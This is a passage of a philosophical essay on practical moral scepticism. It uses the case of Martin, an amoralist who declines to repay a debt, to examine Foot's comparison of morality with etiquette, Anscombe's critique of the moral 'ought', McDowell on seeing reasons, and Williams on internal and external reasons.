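# Moral scepticism and the charge that mysterious moral reasons invite it

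## What kind of scepticism is at issue, and what would make a moral reason mysterious?

Moral scepticism is a family of views that cast doubt on some part of ordinary moral belief. A sceptic may doubt that anyone knows right from wrong, that right and wrong exist, or that people always have a reason to do what is right. Philosophers have argued over the question "Why be moral?" since the Sophists, the travelling teachers of ancient Greece, disputed the claims of morality, as Beatrix Himmelmann recounts in her introduction to *Why Be Moral?* (Himmelmann and Louden, 2015). The modern dispute is largely about morality's authority. Many philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, hold that moral requirements give everyone a reason to comply, whatever they care about. The British philosopher Philippa Foot replied in 1972 that nobody had explained this authority, and added that talk of it drives some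 people to distrust morality.

Suppose Martin borrows two hundred pounds from a colleague and promises to pay it back by Friday. On Friday he has the money but would rather keep it. The colleague is about to move abroad and will never make trouble for him. A friend reminds Martin that breaking a promise is wrong. Martin agrees, and he accepts that he promised and that cheating a colleague is shabby, but he asks why any of this should matter to him.

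Martin is an amoralist, a person who understands moral claims and sees no reason to act on them. Tilley (2009), in *Dismissive Replies to "Why Should I Be Moral?"*, describes a similar character, Al, who believes that duties of fairness and honesty hold for everyone, whatever their desires or local conventions. Al has no sympathy for other people and no pangs of conscience, and he doubts that he has any reason to change his ways. Telling him that cheating is wrong doesn't help, because he could have predicted that answer. He wants someone to show him that its being wrong is a reason for him not to cheat.

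Martin is sure that breaking promises is wrong, but he is unmoved by that fact. People who hear his question often take it for a doubt about moral knowledge, about how the friend knows that breaking promises is wrong or what justifies the belief. Someone with that doubt could be in nearly the reverse position to Martin's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) stresses that the doubt need have little effect on conduct, since a person may think that no moral belief is justified but still hold the usual moral beliefs and be as strongly moved by them as anyone else.

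Martin is not an error theorist either. Error theory is the view that people try to state facts when they make moral judgements, but that these judgements are systematically untrue because there are no such facts. Its best-known defender is the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie. An error theorist would tell the friend that breaking the promise is neither wrong nor morally permissible, since either would be a moral fact. On this view Martin's question hardly arises, because there is no moral requirement that he could have a reason to meet.

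Martin has arrived at practical moral scepticism, the view that people do not always have a reason, or an adequate reason, to do what morality requires. This is a doubt about reasons for action, whereas doubts about knowledge concern reasons for belief. Practical scepticism allows that moral claims can be true and known, unlike error theory, which holds that they are untrue and so cannot be known.

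The words "or an adequate reason" allow for two kinds of practical sceptic. Some say that people sometimes have no reason at all to do what morality requires. Others say only that people sometimes lack an adequate reason, meaning one that no opposing reason outweighs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Moral Skepticism* shows that the plausibility of either claim depends on what can count as a reason. If only self-interest counts, the first claim is hard to defend, because even a slight risk of trouble, perhaps from the colleague's friends in the office, gives Martin some reason to pay. The second claim is much more plausible, because it needs only one case in which wrongdoing serves a person's interests best. The encyclopedia's example is a man who would greatly enjoy killing someone he hates and who will die too soon to suffer for it.

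If harm to other people can also be a reason, the sceptic can no longer rely on most of these easy cases. The dying man has a reason not to kill, and the colleague's loss counts against keeping the money even if Martin doesn't care about it. A sceptic could still argue that the reasons on the two sides are sometimes equal or impossible to compare, so Martin would be rational either way. That conclusion is much milder and probably should not be called scepticism.

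Martin's question is also about one act, not his character. Even a selfish man has reason not to become a habitual cheat, because he would probably suffer for it eventually. It does not follow that he has reason to pay this debt.

### Oughts and reasons

The standard vocabulary for this dispute comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A hypothetical imperative is an "ought" that gives a person reason to act only because of something that person wants or has an interest in. Kant's examples include a doctor's rules for curing a patient and a poisoner's rules for killing a victim, and he observes that anyone can escape such a rule by giving up the aim. A categorical imperative is an "ought" that gives every rational person reason to act, whatever that person wants. Kant held that moral requirements are categorical, and that only a categorical imperative deserves to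 be called a moral law.

One of Kant's illustrations comes close to Martin's case. "You ought not to make a deceiving promise" may be a command, or it may be disguised advice to avoid such promises because you will lose your credit if people find out. Kant admitted that no example could settle which it is, since someone who seems to act from duty may always be moved by a hidden fear of disgrace. With his colleague safely abroad, Martin has little reason to follow the advice, but the command, if there is one, still applies to him. Unlike the advice, the command would have unconditional authority, the supposed power of moral requirements to give reasons to everyone, independently of anyone's concerns.

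Bernard Williams drew a related distinction in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). An internal reason is one that a person could reach by sound deliberation from their motivational set, his term for everything in a person that can move them to act, including desires, loyalties, projects and dispositions to evaluate. If Martin wants to be someone people can trust, he has an internal reason to pay, even if he has not yet made the connection. An external reason is a supposed reason that holds whether or not the person could reach it in this way. If nothing in Martin would lead him to pay, however clearly he thought about it, any reason he still has to pay must be external.

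Williams warned against treating external reasons and categorical imperatives as the same thing. A family might tell a son that his ancestry is a reason to join the army, whatever he thinks of soldiering, and that reason need not be a moral one. Categorical imperatives could also hold without external reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard and the Australian philosopher Michael Smith both tie reasons to motivation, but think that every agent who met the right conditions of rationality would be moved in the same way. If they are right, Martin, like everyone else, can reason his way to paying his debt after all. A defender of unconditional authority can therefore argue either for external reasons or that sound deliberation leads to morality from any starting point, and objections to one defence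 may not apply to the other.

### Three complaints about mystery

Critics find unconditional authority mysterious for different reasons. Some say that the claim to such authority has no clear meaning. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, Foot considered the ordinary senses of "have to". A man has to go along if strong men are pulling him, and someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or suffer for it. Yet people are supposed to "have to" keep their promises even when nothing forces them to and there is no penalty for breaking them. Foot found no sense of the words that fit this case, and called it "uncertain whether the doctrine of the categorical imperative even makes sense".

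As it stands, this complaint is hard to sustain. A defender can say that a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, and that a moral reason counts in favour of it for everyone. Martin would understand this but not believe it. Foot replied that pointing out that people *call* moral considerations reasons ignores the problem. She wanted to know what separates considerations that really have this force from those that merely come with an "ought" attached. That is a fair demand, but it sounds more like a request for grounds than for a meaning.

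Other critics understand the claim but think that nothing in the world could make it true, just as many people know what a ghost would be and are confident that there are none. Mackie's objection to objective moral values was of this sort, and unlike the complaint about meaning, it leads towards error theory. A claim cannot be both meaningless and false, so critics need to say which charge they are making. Williams left the matter open, concluding that statements of external reasons are "false, or incoherent, or really something else misleadingly expressed".

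The remaining complaint is about explanation. Williams held that people must sometimes be able to act for a reason if it is a reason for action at all, and that it must then help to explain what they did. A reason unconnected to Martin's motivations could not, by itself, explain his paying. Kant had already conceded part of this. He thought human beings could not explain how the bare thought of a law, with nothing in it to please or frighten anyone, could interest a person in obeying it. On the last page of the *Groundwork* he wrote that we do not comprehend the necessity of the moral imperative, but that we do comprehend "its incomprehensibility".

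Kant did not regard this as a defect in his theory. Explaining the moral law by some interest it serves would turn it into a hypothetical imperative, so anyone who demands that kind of explanation is asking him to give up his view. He also held that morality interests us because it is valid for us, not the other way round. This is a reasonable defence against anyone who concludes that the moral law does not exist just because nobody can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but they had good evidence that it did work, and Kant needs comparable support for the moral law. He rests his case on freedom, which he says we must presuppose whenever we think of ourselves as acting on reasons, and he grants that nobody can explain how freedom is possible either.

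So a philosopher may answer one complaint and still face another. A moral realist, who holds that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, may explain clearly what makes it true that Martin ought to pay, yet have no explanation of how that truth could motivate him to do it.

### The argument, step by step

The charge that mysterious moral reasons invite scepticism combines a point about philosophy with a guess about people. Set out in full, it has four steps:

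1. People present morality as having unconditional authority. (*An observation about how people teach and talk.*)
2. No one can say what that authority consists in. (*Philosophical.*)
3. People who notice this conclude that morality is a sham. (*Psychological.*)
4. An account of morality tied to human concerns would not have this effect. (*Psychological.*)

Anyone who accepts all four has grounds to think that the friend who tells Martin he must pay, no matter what he cares about, is doing morality a disservice.

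Arguments for the philosophical step do not support the psychological ones. Perhaps no one can say what unconditional authority consists in, but hardly anybody outside philosophy departments has noticed. Or a Kantian may have an excellent but difficult account of it, and people may go on distrusting a sound doctrine. What people conclude from a certain way of talking is a matter for observation, and Foot offered none. She remarked in closing that talk of the moral law's authority has persuaded some people and left others distrustful, but she did not say how many there were of each.

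The word "sham" also hides a missing step in the reasoning. If no one can say what gives moral requirements their authority, Martin may fairly wonder whether he has a reason to pay, which is practical scepticism. To conclude that cheating is not wrong, he would also have to assume that an act is wrong only if everyone has a reason to avoid it. Or he might do neither and simply come to distrust the people who lecture him. A survey finding of widespread "scepticism about morality" could reflect any of these responses.

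It is also unclear which mystery ordinary people are supposed to notice. They may simply notice that when they ask why they ought to do something, they are told again, more firmly, that they ought to. It seems unlikely that many of them lose their respect for promises because they have looked for the facts that would make an external reason true and found none.

The last step is a comparison, so it needs evidence about both sides. Suppose the friend instead tells Martin that promises matter because people care about being able to rely on one another. That reason is not mysterious, but Martin can answer that he does not much care, and the friend can no longer reply that he has a reason to keep his promises whatever he cares about. Some listeners may find this account more honest and keep their promises more willingly, while others may take it as permission to opt out.

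### Giving up the authority and keeping the morality

Whatever the psychology turns out to be, someone who rejects unconditional authority has not thereby rejected morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the options by means of three claims that cannot all be true:

- A person has a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire of theirs.
- If an act is wrong for a person, that person has a reason not to do it.
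- Some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever they want.

The encyclopedia's example is Hitler's order of genocide. If the order served some of his desires and frustrated none, the first claim implies that he had no reason not to give it. The second then implies that it was not wrong for him to give it, which contradicts the third. Many philosophers avoid the contradiction by denying that all reasons depend on desires. Error theorists such as Mackie hold that moral judgements assert a link between wrongness and reasons, that no such reasons exist, and that the judgements are therefore untrue. Foot gave up the second claim, which is a form of moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements necessarily give every rational agent reason to comply. She could then say that the genocide was as wrong as anyone supposed, but that its wrongness did not guarantee Hitler a reason to refrain.

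Foot's position depends on separating two things that tend to be conflated under the word "categorical". A requirement may *apply* to a person regardless of what they want, and it may *give a reason* to a person regardless of what they want. Foot thought that moral requirements plainly do the first. On her view, the moral "ought" is non-hypothetical because it is not withdrawn when the person has no relevant desire, and the rules of etiquette contain "oughts" of that sort too. So Martin ought to pay even though he is indifferent. The friend can call him dishonest, and the colleague can demand the money, but if Foot is right, they cannot prove that he has made a mistake in reasoning. Foot writes that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

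According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), Foot continued to think that facts about human life settle what counts as right and wrong, and doubted only whether those facts give everybody a reason. Critics are therefore mistaken when they take her to have reduced morality to convention, or to whatever people happen to like. Nor did she hold that all reasons depend on desire, since she allowed that a person's own interests give them reasons whether they care about those interests or not. The desires she based moral reasons on need not be selfish. In her view, someone who wants other people to be well off for their sake, and not for the credit, has all the reason they need to be charitable, and their charity is not inferior for resting on that desire.

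## Is the moral "ought" different in kind from the "ought" of etiquette?

Foot uses a comparison with etiquette to support her claim that a moral requirement can apply to Martin without giving him a reason. She was writing for philosophers who had given up most of Kant's ethics. Foot observed that they still thought he had established beyond doubt that moral judgements are not hypothetical imperatives, and she set out to show that he had not established this.

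### Two uses of "should"

If you advise a traveller to take a certain train because you believe he is going home, you take the advice back when he tells you he has decided to go somewhere else. You would also take it back if you learned that the train did not stop at his town, or that there was a better one. Once a "should" of this kind is no longer connected to what the person wants, Foot calls it "unsupported and in need of support". The want can be a lasting one. Someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up in the morning and work, even on mornings when the thought of being one does not appeal to them.

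The friend who tells Martin that he should repay the money need not withdraw the claim when Martin turns out not to care. Foot's *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971), an earlier version of the paper, says that a fact about the act supports a moral "should", for instance that the act deprives innocent people of life or liberty.

This does not give Kant the distinction he needed, because the "should" of club rules and etiquette also applies regardless of what a person wants. It depends only on the rule. Suppose a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room, and the member replies that he is resigning tomorrow and cares nothing for his reputation in the club. The secretary does not say "Sorry, I was mistaken." Similarly, etiquette requires people to answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if they think the rule is nonsense.

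People don't withdraw the "should" in the smoking-room rule when someone doesn't care about etiquette. If that were enough to make a "should" a categorical imperative, the rule would be one, which no Kantian would accept. Kantians think that anyone may reasonably ask why they should bother about etiquette, and may ignore it until they get an answer. So by "categorical" they must mean something more, that moral considerations, unlike considerations of etiquette, automatically give everyone a reason to act. The way people use "should" cannot establish this, since they use it the same way in both cases.

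The 1971 version puts the point as a dilemma. Either people can create reasons for action by making up silly rules and attaching a "should" to them, or a "should" of this kind can come without a reason. Hardly anyone will accept the first. Anyone who accepts the second has to explain why the moral "should" always comes with a reason, and Foot complained that her opponents never explained this.

The argument is sound, but it removes only one ground for believing in unconditional authority. Moral judgements could still have that authority even if statements about etiquette use the same words and lack it. To reach her stronger conclusion, that moral judgements "have no better claim to be categorical imperatives" than statements about etiquette, Foot also had to answer the other attempts to set morality apart.

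### Is the amoralist irrational?

Foot holds that an amoralist like Martin is villainous but not inconsistent. Some philosophers had tried to show that such a man contradicts himself. They might say that Martin accepts the rule against breaking promises and then disregards it. But he accepts it only in the sense that he knows what it requires and agrees that he would be breaking it. He has not adopted it as a rule for his own conduct, any more than a guest who knows which fork to use has resolved to use it. They might also point out that Martin would object if someone cheated him. He surely would, but a person can want other people to pay their debts without wanting to pay his own.

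But people can be irrational without contradicting themselves. In Foot's view, they act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes or do what they can expect to be bad for them. If Martin gets away with keeping the money, he has done neither. A Kantian will object that this definition settles the dispute in advance, and the objection is fair, since Foot doesn't argue for the definition.

The half of the definition about what is bad for a person raises a further difficulty for Foot, because she still thought that self-interest gives everyone reasons. Hacker-Wright (2021) points out in *Notes to Philippa Foot* that Michael Smith thought he was arguing against her when he claimed that not all reasons can be hypothetical imperatives, although she agreed with him. If a man who does not care about his future health still has a reason to protect it, why should Martin have no reason to prevent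 his colleague's loss just because he does not care about it?

Foot had the material for an answer in her article *Moral Beliefs* (1959). There she argued that everyone has reason to avoid injury, because people need working limbs for almost anything else they want to do. Martin's health serves his purposes in this way, and his colleague's bank balance does not. The answer has a cost, though, because it traces the reason back to Martin's purposes after all. In the same article she had tried to show that justice benefits the just person too, which would have given Martin a reason of self-interest to pay. By 1972 she had dropped that claim, partly because of cases in which acting justly costs a person a great deal. (She changed her mind again later in life.)

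### Looking for a special "must"

Defenders of the categorical imperative often say that morality has "binding force" or that nobody can escape it. Foot asked what these phrases add. They may mean that a man cannot stop being dishonest by not caring about honesty. That is true, and Foot had insisted on it in 1971. A man can avoid being a bad husband by never marrying, but whatever way of life he chooses, he will be morally good or bad. But something similar is true of manners, since a man who ignores etiquette is rude whatever he thinks of it.

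The words "must" and "have to" do not set the moral "ought" apart either. Besides the man whom others drag along and the patient who has to stay in bed, Foot considered a nurse who has to make her rounds and a passenger who has to run for a train. The last two are closer to the moral case, because neither person need be thinking of a penalty. But the nurse has to make her rounds only because she accepts her job, which she could give up, and Kantians do not think that anyone can give up moral obligations in this way.

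Foot found no suitable meaning and suggested that there might be none. People can feel as if they are falling without believing that they are moving downwards, and nobody concludes that there must be a special sense of "falling" in which they really are. Similarly, people may feel that they have to keep their promises even when nothing forces them to and they face no penalty. It may be a mistake to look for a special sense of "have to" that would make this feeling correct. Foot thought that upbringing could explain the feeling, since adults enforce moral rules much more strictly than rules of etiquette. She suspected that this strictness had more to do with the idea of a categorical imperative than its defenders would like to admit.

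Strict teaching can instil accurate feelings as well as misleading ones. Parents are stern with children who run into the road, and the alarm an adult still feels at the kerb is a response to real danger. So if Foot is right that strict teaching makes morality *feel* inescapable, her opponents can no longer use that feeling as evidence, but they may have other evidence. She claimed little more than this, writing that we cannot quote such feelings in support of the categorical imperative. Her explanation would be easy to test. If it is right, people whose families drilled them in etiquette as severely as in honesty should feel much the same "must" about both. That seems likely enough, but Foot did not look into it.

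Her opponents can still reply that even if repaying the debt serves nothing Martin cares about, he *ought* to care about his colleague. Foot agreed that morally he ought to. But if Martin doubts that a moral "ought" gives him a reason to pay, he will also doubt that it gives him a reason to care. Saying the word more emphatically does not help, and she compared people who rely on emphasis to people trying to give the "ought" a "magic force". The 1971 version makes a related point about the sentence "One ought to be moral". It is an empty truth if it means that morally one ought to be moral, and a claim about prudence if it means that being moral is in one's interest. Foot had never found anyone who could explain a third "ought" that belonged to no particular system of rules or aims.

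### The charge of deception

Foot closed by remarking that talk of the moral law's authority leaves some people distrustful, and that people often feel, "even if obscurely, that there is an element of deception in the official line". She was blunter in the earlier version, where she wrote that many people are uneasy about such talk and fear, "like Thrasymachus, that they may be being tricked", and called their scepticism "well grounded".

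Foot offered no evidence in either version. The only distrustful person she named is Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, and he is an odd choice. He holds that justice is whatever suits the people in power, and that injustice pays better. He suspects that someone is profiting from other people's morality, and he could suspect this while finding the words "you must" clear. Foot endorsed a different scepticism. She thought that many of the statements people use to bolster the authority of the moral law have no meaning except as expressions of feeling. A person could agree with her and still have no objection to keeping promises.

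The word "deception" is also too strong for what Foot described. Parents who tell a child that he simply must not lie are not usually deceiving him, since their own parents told them the same thing and they feel it too. "Illusion", which she used a page earlier, fits better.

Foot's account of moral teaching also makes the distrust harder to explain. If strict teaching leaves people feeling bound, it should work on most of those who hear it, and something else must explain why the rest turn away. Perhaps they caught their teachers breaking the rules, or perhaps they grew tired of being preached at. Neither has much to do with whether a philosopher can define "binding force". Foot hoped that people might be less likely to abandon morality if they saw themselves as volunteers for it, but she had no evidence for that either.

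### A law without a lawgiver

Fourteen years before Foot's paper, Elizabeth Anscombe had also attacked the moral "ought", for different reasons. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she objected to the special moral use of the word, in which "ought" implies an absolute verdict on what someone has done, like a court's verdict of guilty. She had no objection to the everyday use, in which a machine ought to have oil because it runs badly without it, just as a plant needs certain surroundings because it will not flourish without them.

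Anscombe explained this use historically. Aristotle could call a man a scoundrel or an action unjust, but he had no blanket term like "wrong" in the sense of "illicit". Christianity took from the Torah the idea that divine law requires people to act virtuously, and over many centuries "ought" acquired the sense of "bound by law". Later, many people stopped believing in a divine lawgiver but kept the word and its special emphasis. Anscombe compared this to a society that had abolished and forgotten its criminal law and its courts but still called certain acts "criminal". A philosopher who came across such a society might decide that the word got its meaning from a peculiar feeling. She thought the notion of obligation had already outlasted the belief behind it when David Hume examined it, and that the moral "ought" had become "a word of mere mesmeric force".

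She considered several replacements for God as the source of obligation and rejected them all. A society's norms can be vile. She found Kant's idea of making laws for oneself absurd, because a legislator needs superior power, and compared it to calling each of a person's decisions a majority vote of one to nil. Nor could obligations rest on a contract, she argued, because people cannot enter into one without knowing it. She advised dropping the moral "ought" and asking instead whether an act is, for example, unjust or untruthful.

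One of Anscombe's examples is close to Martin's case. A customer orders potatoes, the grocer delivers them and sends a bill, and so, in normal circumstances, the customer owes him money. If the customer refuses to pay, he is a "bilker", a kind of cheat, and bilking is a kind of injustice. This reasoning uses no special moral "ought". Anscombe adds in brackets that none of this will affect what the customer does unless he wants to commit or avoid acts of injustice.

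Foot acknowledged in a footnote that she had learned from Anscombe but said that her own view was different, without explaining how. The main difference is that Anscombe wanted to get rid of the moral "ought", which she thought had no reasonable sense without a divine lawgiver, while Foot was content to keep it. Foot thought a society uses the word to express its demands, and that it is as meaningful as the "should" of a club rule. She objected only to the claim that it gives everyone a reason. Anscombe also traced the word's air of authority to a lost belief in a divine lawgiver, whereas Foot traced it to a strict upbringing, which believers and atheists may have in common.

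Belief in God would help less in convincing Martin than Anscombe's history suggests, because he could still ask why he should obey God. Some people object that a believer must first judge that he ought to obey divine law. Anscombe replied that the moral "ought" gets its sense from that law, so the objection is like asking a court to rule on whether to accept its rulings. This is a good answer to someone who wants another law behind divine law, but Martin wants a reason, and he could ask for one even if he knew exactly what the law required of him.

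The word's history does not prove that it is now meaningless. People who say that the sun rises no longer believe that it travels round the earth, yet they understand one another. Anscombe also needs to show that "morally ought" has not gained a new sense since people stopped believing in the lawgiver, and she discussed the possible new senses in only a page or two. Foot proposed one that Anscombe did not consider in quite this form. It avoids Anscombe's objection to social norms, because Foot did not claim that a society's demands are good, or that anyone has a reason to meet them just because society makes them.

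### How far the comparison with manners holds

Many readers feel there must be something wrong with comparing theft to answering an invitation in the wrong grammatical person. Some of them take the comparison to mean that morality is as conventional as manners, which Foot never believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from *Moral Beliefs* in which someone claims that people have a duty to clasp their hands three times an hour. Foot argued that this would not be a moral judgement unless the person could connect the clasping with some human good or harm. Her comparison concerns only reasons, so it doesn't require morality and etiquette to have anything else in common.

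The American Kant scholar Lewis White Beck replied to the 1971 version in *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical Imperatives* (Beck 1971). He pointed out that manners vary from place to place, so someone who dislikes the local code can move to a country where people tolerate or even insist on the behaviour it forbids. He allowed that moral rules such as "Give to beggars" may vary too. But he took the categorical imperative to be a second-order principle that tests such rules, and argued that people cannot escape it, just as they cannot escape the rules of logic. Nobody can give a reason for reasoning logically without relying on logic, yet few people count that against logic. Beck thought Kant was entitled to treat the demand for a reason to be moral in the same way.

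If morality resembled logic, logic would be a better model for Kant's purposes than etiquette. But someone who gives up logic can no longer argue, make plans or sensibly ask for a reason, whereas Martin can give up keeping his promises and still do all three. For the comparison to hold, a Kantian has to show that immoral people break some rule of reasoning, a claim Foot disputed.

Beck also observed that many thoughtful people stop asking "Why shouldn't I?" once they hear that an act would be unjust, and he thought this was enough to explain how the moral "ought" works. It may well explain how people use the word. But some people are just as satisfied to hear that a thing "isn't done", and Beck would not have concluded from this that etiquette gives everyone a reason to follow it.

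D. Z. Phillips raised another objection, that a person can resign from a club or shun polite society but cannot opt out of morality. Bakhurst (2022) endorses it in *Categorical Moral Requirements*. This is a fair point about the smoking room, since the rule there no longer applies to a member who has left the club. It is less effective against etiquette, because a man who has renounced good manners is still rude to the people he meets. In any case, the impossibility of opting out shows only that moral requirements continue to apply, which Foot had accepted from the start.

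Morality and etiquette differ more in importance. Someone who answers an invitation in the wrong grammatical person harms nobody, while thieves and murderers take things that people badly need. Foot agreed, writing that people will fight for liberty and justice because these are "the kinds of ends that arouse devotion", whereas to sacrifice a great deal for etiquette one would have to be "under the spell of the emphatic 'ought'". The difference in importance explains why most people have much stronger reasons to be honest than to be polite. But it doesn't yet give Martin a reason to keep his promise, because he is indifferent to what makes the promise important to other people.

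A critic can go further and say that the colleague's loss gives Martin a reason whether or not he cares about it. Everyday manners lend this some support. Writing to a bereaved friend is good manners, and most people would say there is a reason to do it, because the friend may otherwise feel forgotten. There is no comparable reason to answer an invitation in the third person. So what matters seems to be whether a rule protects something, not whether people call it morality or etiquette. This critic no longer tries to derive morality's authority from the word "ought", and to that extent Foot has won. But the examples of the smoking room and the invitation cannot refute the new claim, because those rules protect so little. To resist it, Foot has to rely on her view that other people's good gives a person reasons only if that person cares about it.

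### Seeing a reason

John McDowell challenged that view in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978). Suppose an honest debtor is in Martin's position. Both men know that the colleague lent the money and that it is due on Friday, but only the honest debtor pays. McDowell denied that the two see these facts in the same way. He was opposing the natural view that they share a "neutral conception of the facts" (quoted in Sinhababu's *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, 2016) and that the debtor's reason to pay depends on a desire Martin lacks, which makes paying attractive to him.

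According to Bakhurst, McDowell thought that to have a moral reason is to see some feature of a situation as calling for a certain action. A man who notices that his words have embarrassed someone sees her embarrassment as a reason to apologise, without also having to consult a desire to spare people embarrassment. He does want to make amends, but he wants to because he sees that he has a reason. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and a kind person's reason for helping someone is that the situation requires it. On this account, the honest debtor sees that his colleague has a claim on him, while Martin sees only that two hundred pounds is at stake and that the man is about to leave the country.

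McDowell also held that a moral reason can "silence" the considerations against it, so that they no longer count. A judge who knows that the accused is innocent does not weigh the innocence against the convenience of a conviction. Bakhurst points out that less serious moral reasons do not have this effect, since a person may have a good enough non-moral reason to tell a trivial lie. So if silencing makes a requirement categorical, only the weightier moral requirements are categorical.

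Sinhababu thinks that desire can explain everything McDowell describes. He compares a hungry person who sees ripe strawberries with a kind person who sees a pedestrian with a broken leg. Each quickly notices ways of getting what they want and ignores the birdsong. A slow queue annoys the hungry person, and a phone without a signal upsets the kind person. Seeing the fruit strengthens the hungry person's feeling, and hearing the pedestrian moan strengthens the kind person's. McDowell already accepts that desire is at work in hunger, so it is simpler to suppose that it is at work in kindness too.

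This is plausible as psychology, and it casts doubt on McDowell's claim that a kind person's perception of reasons does not involve desire. But what makes someone notice a fact may not be what makes that fact a reason. A nervous hotel guest may be the first to smell smoke, and the smoke is also a reason for the calm guests to leave. Sinhababu's account of what kind people notice could therefore be correct without settling what counts as a reason for the unkind. The example doesn't show that there are reasons independent of desire, since all the guests want to stay alive.

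McDowell agreed with Foot that people who fail to see a moral reason need not be irrational. They may lack a sensitivity that a better upbringing would have given them. He could therefore accept that Martin has made no mistake in reasoning, but his view still allows that Martin has a reason he cannot see.

Foot had anticipated something like this in 1971. People sometimes say that moral considerations "just do" give reasons, she wrote, but a devotee of etiquette could say the same of his rules. He could claim to *see* that a third-person invitation calls for a third-person reply, and attribute everyone else's indifference to blindness. McDowell needs a way to distinguish him from the honest debtor.

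An example of Bakhurst's suggests a difference between the moral "ought" and the "ought" of etiquette. Harry is about to dismiss an employee, Anthony, and Sukaina tells him that this would be wrong because of the harm it would do. If Harry is unmoved, she can add that Anthony may have dependants whom Harry has forgotten, or may find it very hard to get another job. Someone defending a rule of etiquette has much less to add and will soon be repeating the rule. Bakhurst believes that ordinary reasons like Sukaina's need no deeper principle to support them, though a critic may say that hers is incomplete until someone explains why harm is a reason at all.

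Martin's friend could try the same thing by describing what the colleague went without to lend the money, and how badly the colleague needs it for the move. If this changes Martin's mind, Foot can say that he must have cared a little about his colleague all along. If Martin believes all of it and still sees no reason to pay, a follower of McDowell can insist that the reason exists anyway, but will have to say what makes it a reason for *him*.

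## Can there be a reason that connects with nothing a person cares about?

In *Internal and External Reasons*, Bernard Williams argued that people have only internal reasons. On this view, the colleague's need gives Martin a reason to pay only if it connects, perhaps indirectly, with something in Martin's motivational set. Williams went further than Foot, who made an exception for self-interest, because his argument applies to reasons of every kind.

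### What internal reasons include

Williams began with the simplest version of the idea, that a person has a reason to do something if and only if it would serve one of their desires. He called this the "sub-Humean" model, because people sometimes attribute it to David Hume, whose own view was more complicated. False beliefs pose a problem for the model. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Does he have a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it?

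It would be very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink the petrol he takes for gin. Williams held that he merely thinks he has one. If he drank the petrol, we could explain his action in the usual way, by what he wanted and believed, and the explanation would show that he acted sensibly given his mistake. But Williams did not think this gave him a reason, because he thought that a person's reasons have to do with their rationality and not only with why they act. So a desire gives no reason if it rests on a false belief, like the man's desire to drink what is in this bottle. It also gives no reason for a particular act if the person is wrong to think the act would satisfy it, as the man is when he expects the bottle to satisfy his desire for gin.

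People can also have reasons they do not know about. Suppose that, unknown to Martin, the colleague is about to recommend him for a better job but will change his mind if the money does not arrive. Martin then has an internal reason to pay. Williams added that the unknown fact must bear fairly directly on what the person does. If the connection is remote, we say only that the person *would* have a reason if they knew. He was stricter about unconscious desires. Someone may act out an unconscious wish symbolically, and the wish may explain what they do without giving them a reason to do it.

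Williams also had a broad view of deliberation. In his view, people reason practically when they work out which way of getting something would be cheapest or most pleasant, how to fit two aims into one day, or which of two conflicting aims matters more to them. They also do so when they want an entertaining evening and have to decide what would count as one. Discovering that one thing causes another is not yet practical reasoning.

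Deliberation draws on a person's motivational set and can also change it. People who imagine in detail getting what they want may stop wanting it, and imagination can also give them new desires. If Martin pictured his colleague arriving in a strange city two hundred pounds short, he might find that he minded. If he did, he already had a reason to pay before he pictured it. Since the set also includes loyalties, emotional reactions and unselfish projects, almost everyone will have some internal reason to keep their promises.

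The account is hardest to accept in the case of people who do not want what they need. Williams imagined a man who needs medicine but insists, convincingly, that he has no interest in his health. When we say that this man has a reason to take the medicine, we may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well. But if he does not, and his indifference rests on no false belief and would not change with sound deliberation, then he has no internal reason to take it. Williams accepted this, though he stressed that we could rarely know that all these conditions held. Foot would have said that the man has a reason anyway. Anyone who agrees with her already believes in one external reason, and will want a strong argument for giving up that belief.

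### Owen Wingrave

Williams took his example of an external reason from a story by Henry James. All of Owen Wingrave's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family insists that he must join the army too, though he hates everything about military life. They would not take this back if they learned that no amount of reflection would lead him to enlist, just as Foot's club secretary does not take back the rule about the smoking room. But as Williams imagines them, they also claim that Owen has a *reason* to enlist.

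Williams separated this claim from the question of categorical imperatives, meaning "oughts" that apply to people whatever they want. (Foot would have called these non-hypothetical.) He thought it unclear how "there is a reason for Owen to enlist" relates to "Owen ought to enlist". Some philosophers treat the two as equivalent, so they will take his argument to threaten the moral "ought" as well. Foot did not treat them as equivalent, so she could agree with Williams that Martin may have no reason to pay and still say that he ought to.

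The argument starts from the link between reasons and motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this link with Max and Caroline, who are deciding whether to eat dinner at a restaurant. Caroline mentions its enormous onion rings and Max mentions the difficult parking. Both considerations move each of them somewhat, which is a sign, though perhaps an imperfect one, that both are reasons. Williams set a firmer requirement, that a reason must be able to help explain what someone does.

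Suppose family tradition does give Owen an external reason to enlist. That fact alone could not explain his enlisting, since it was equally true when he had no inclination to enlist. Something in Owen would have to change, and most obviously he would come to believe what his family tells him. Williams granted that such a belief can move a person. A man who thinks that family honour gives him reasons will tend to admire certain ways of life and act accordingly. But by then he has a suitable motive, and so an internal reason. To find out what was true of Owen *before* he changed his mind, Williams had to ask how Owen could come to hold the belief.

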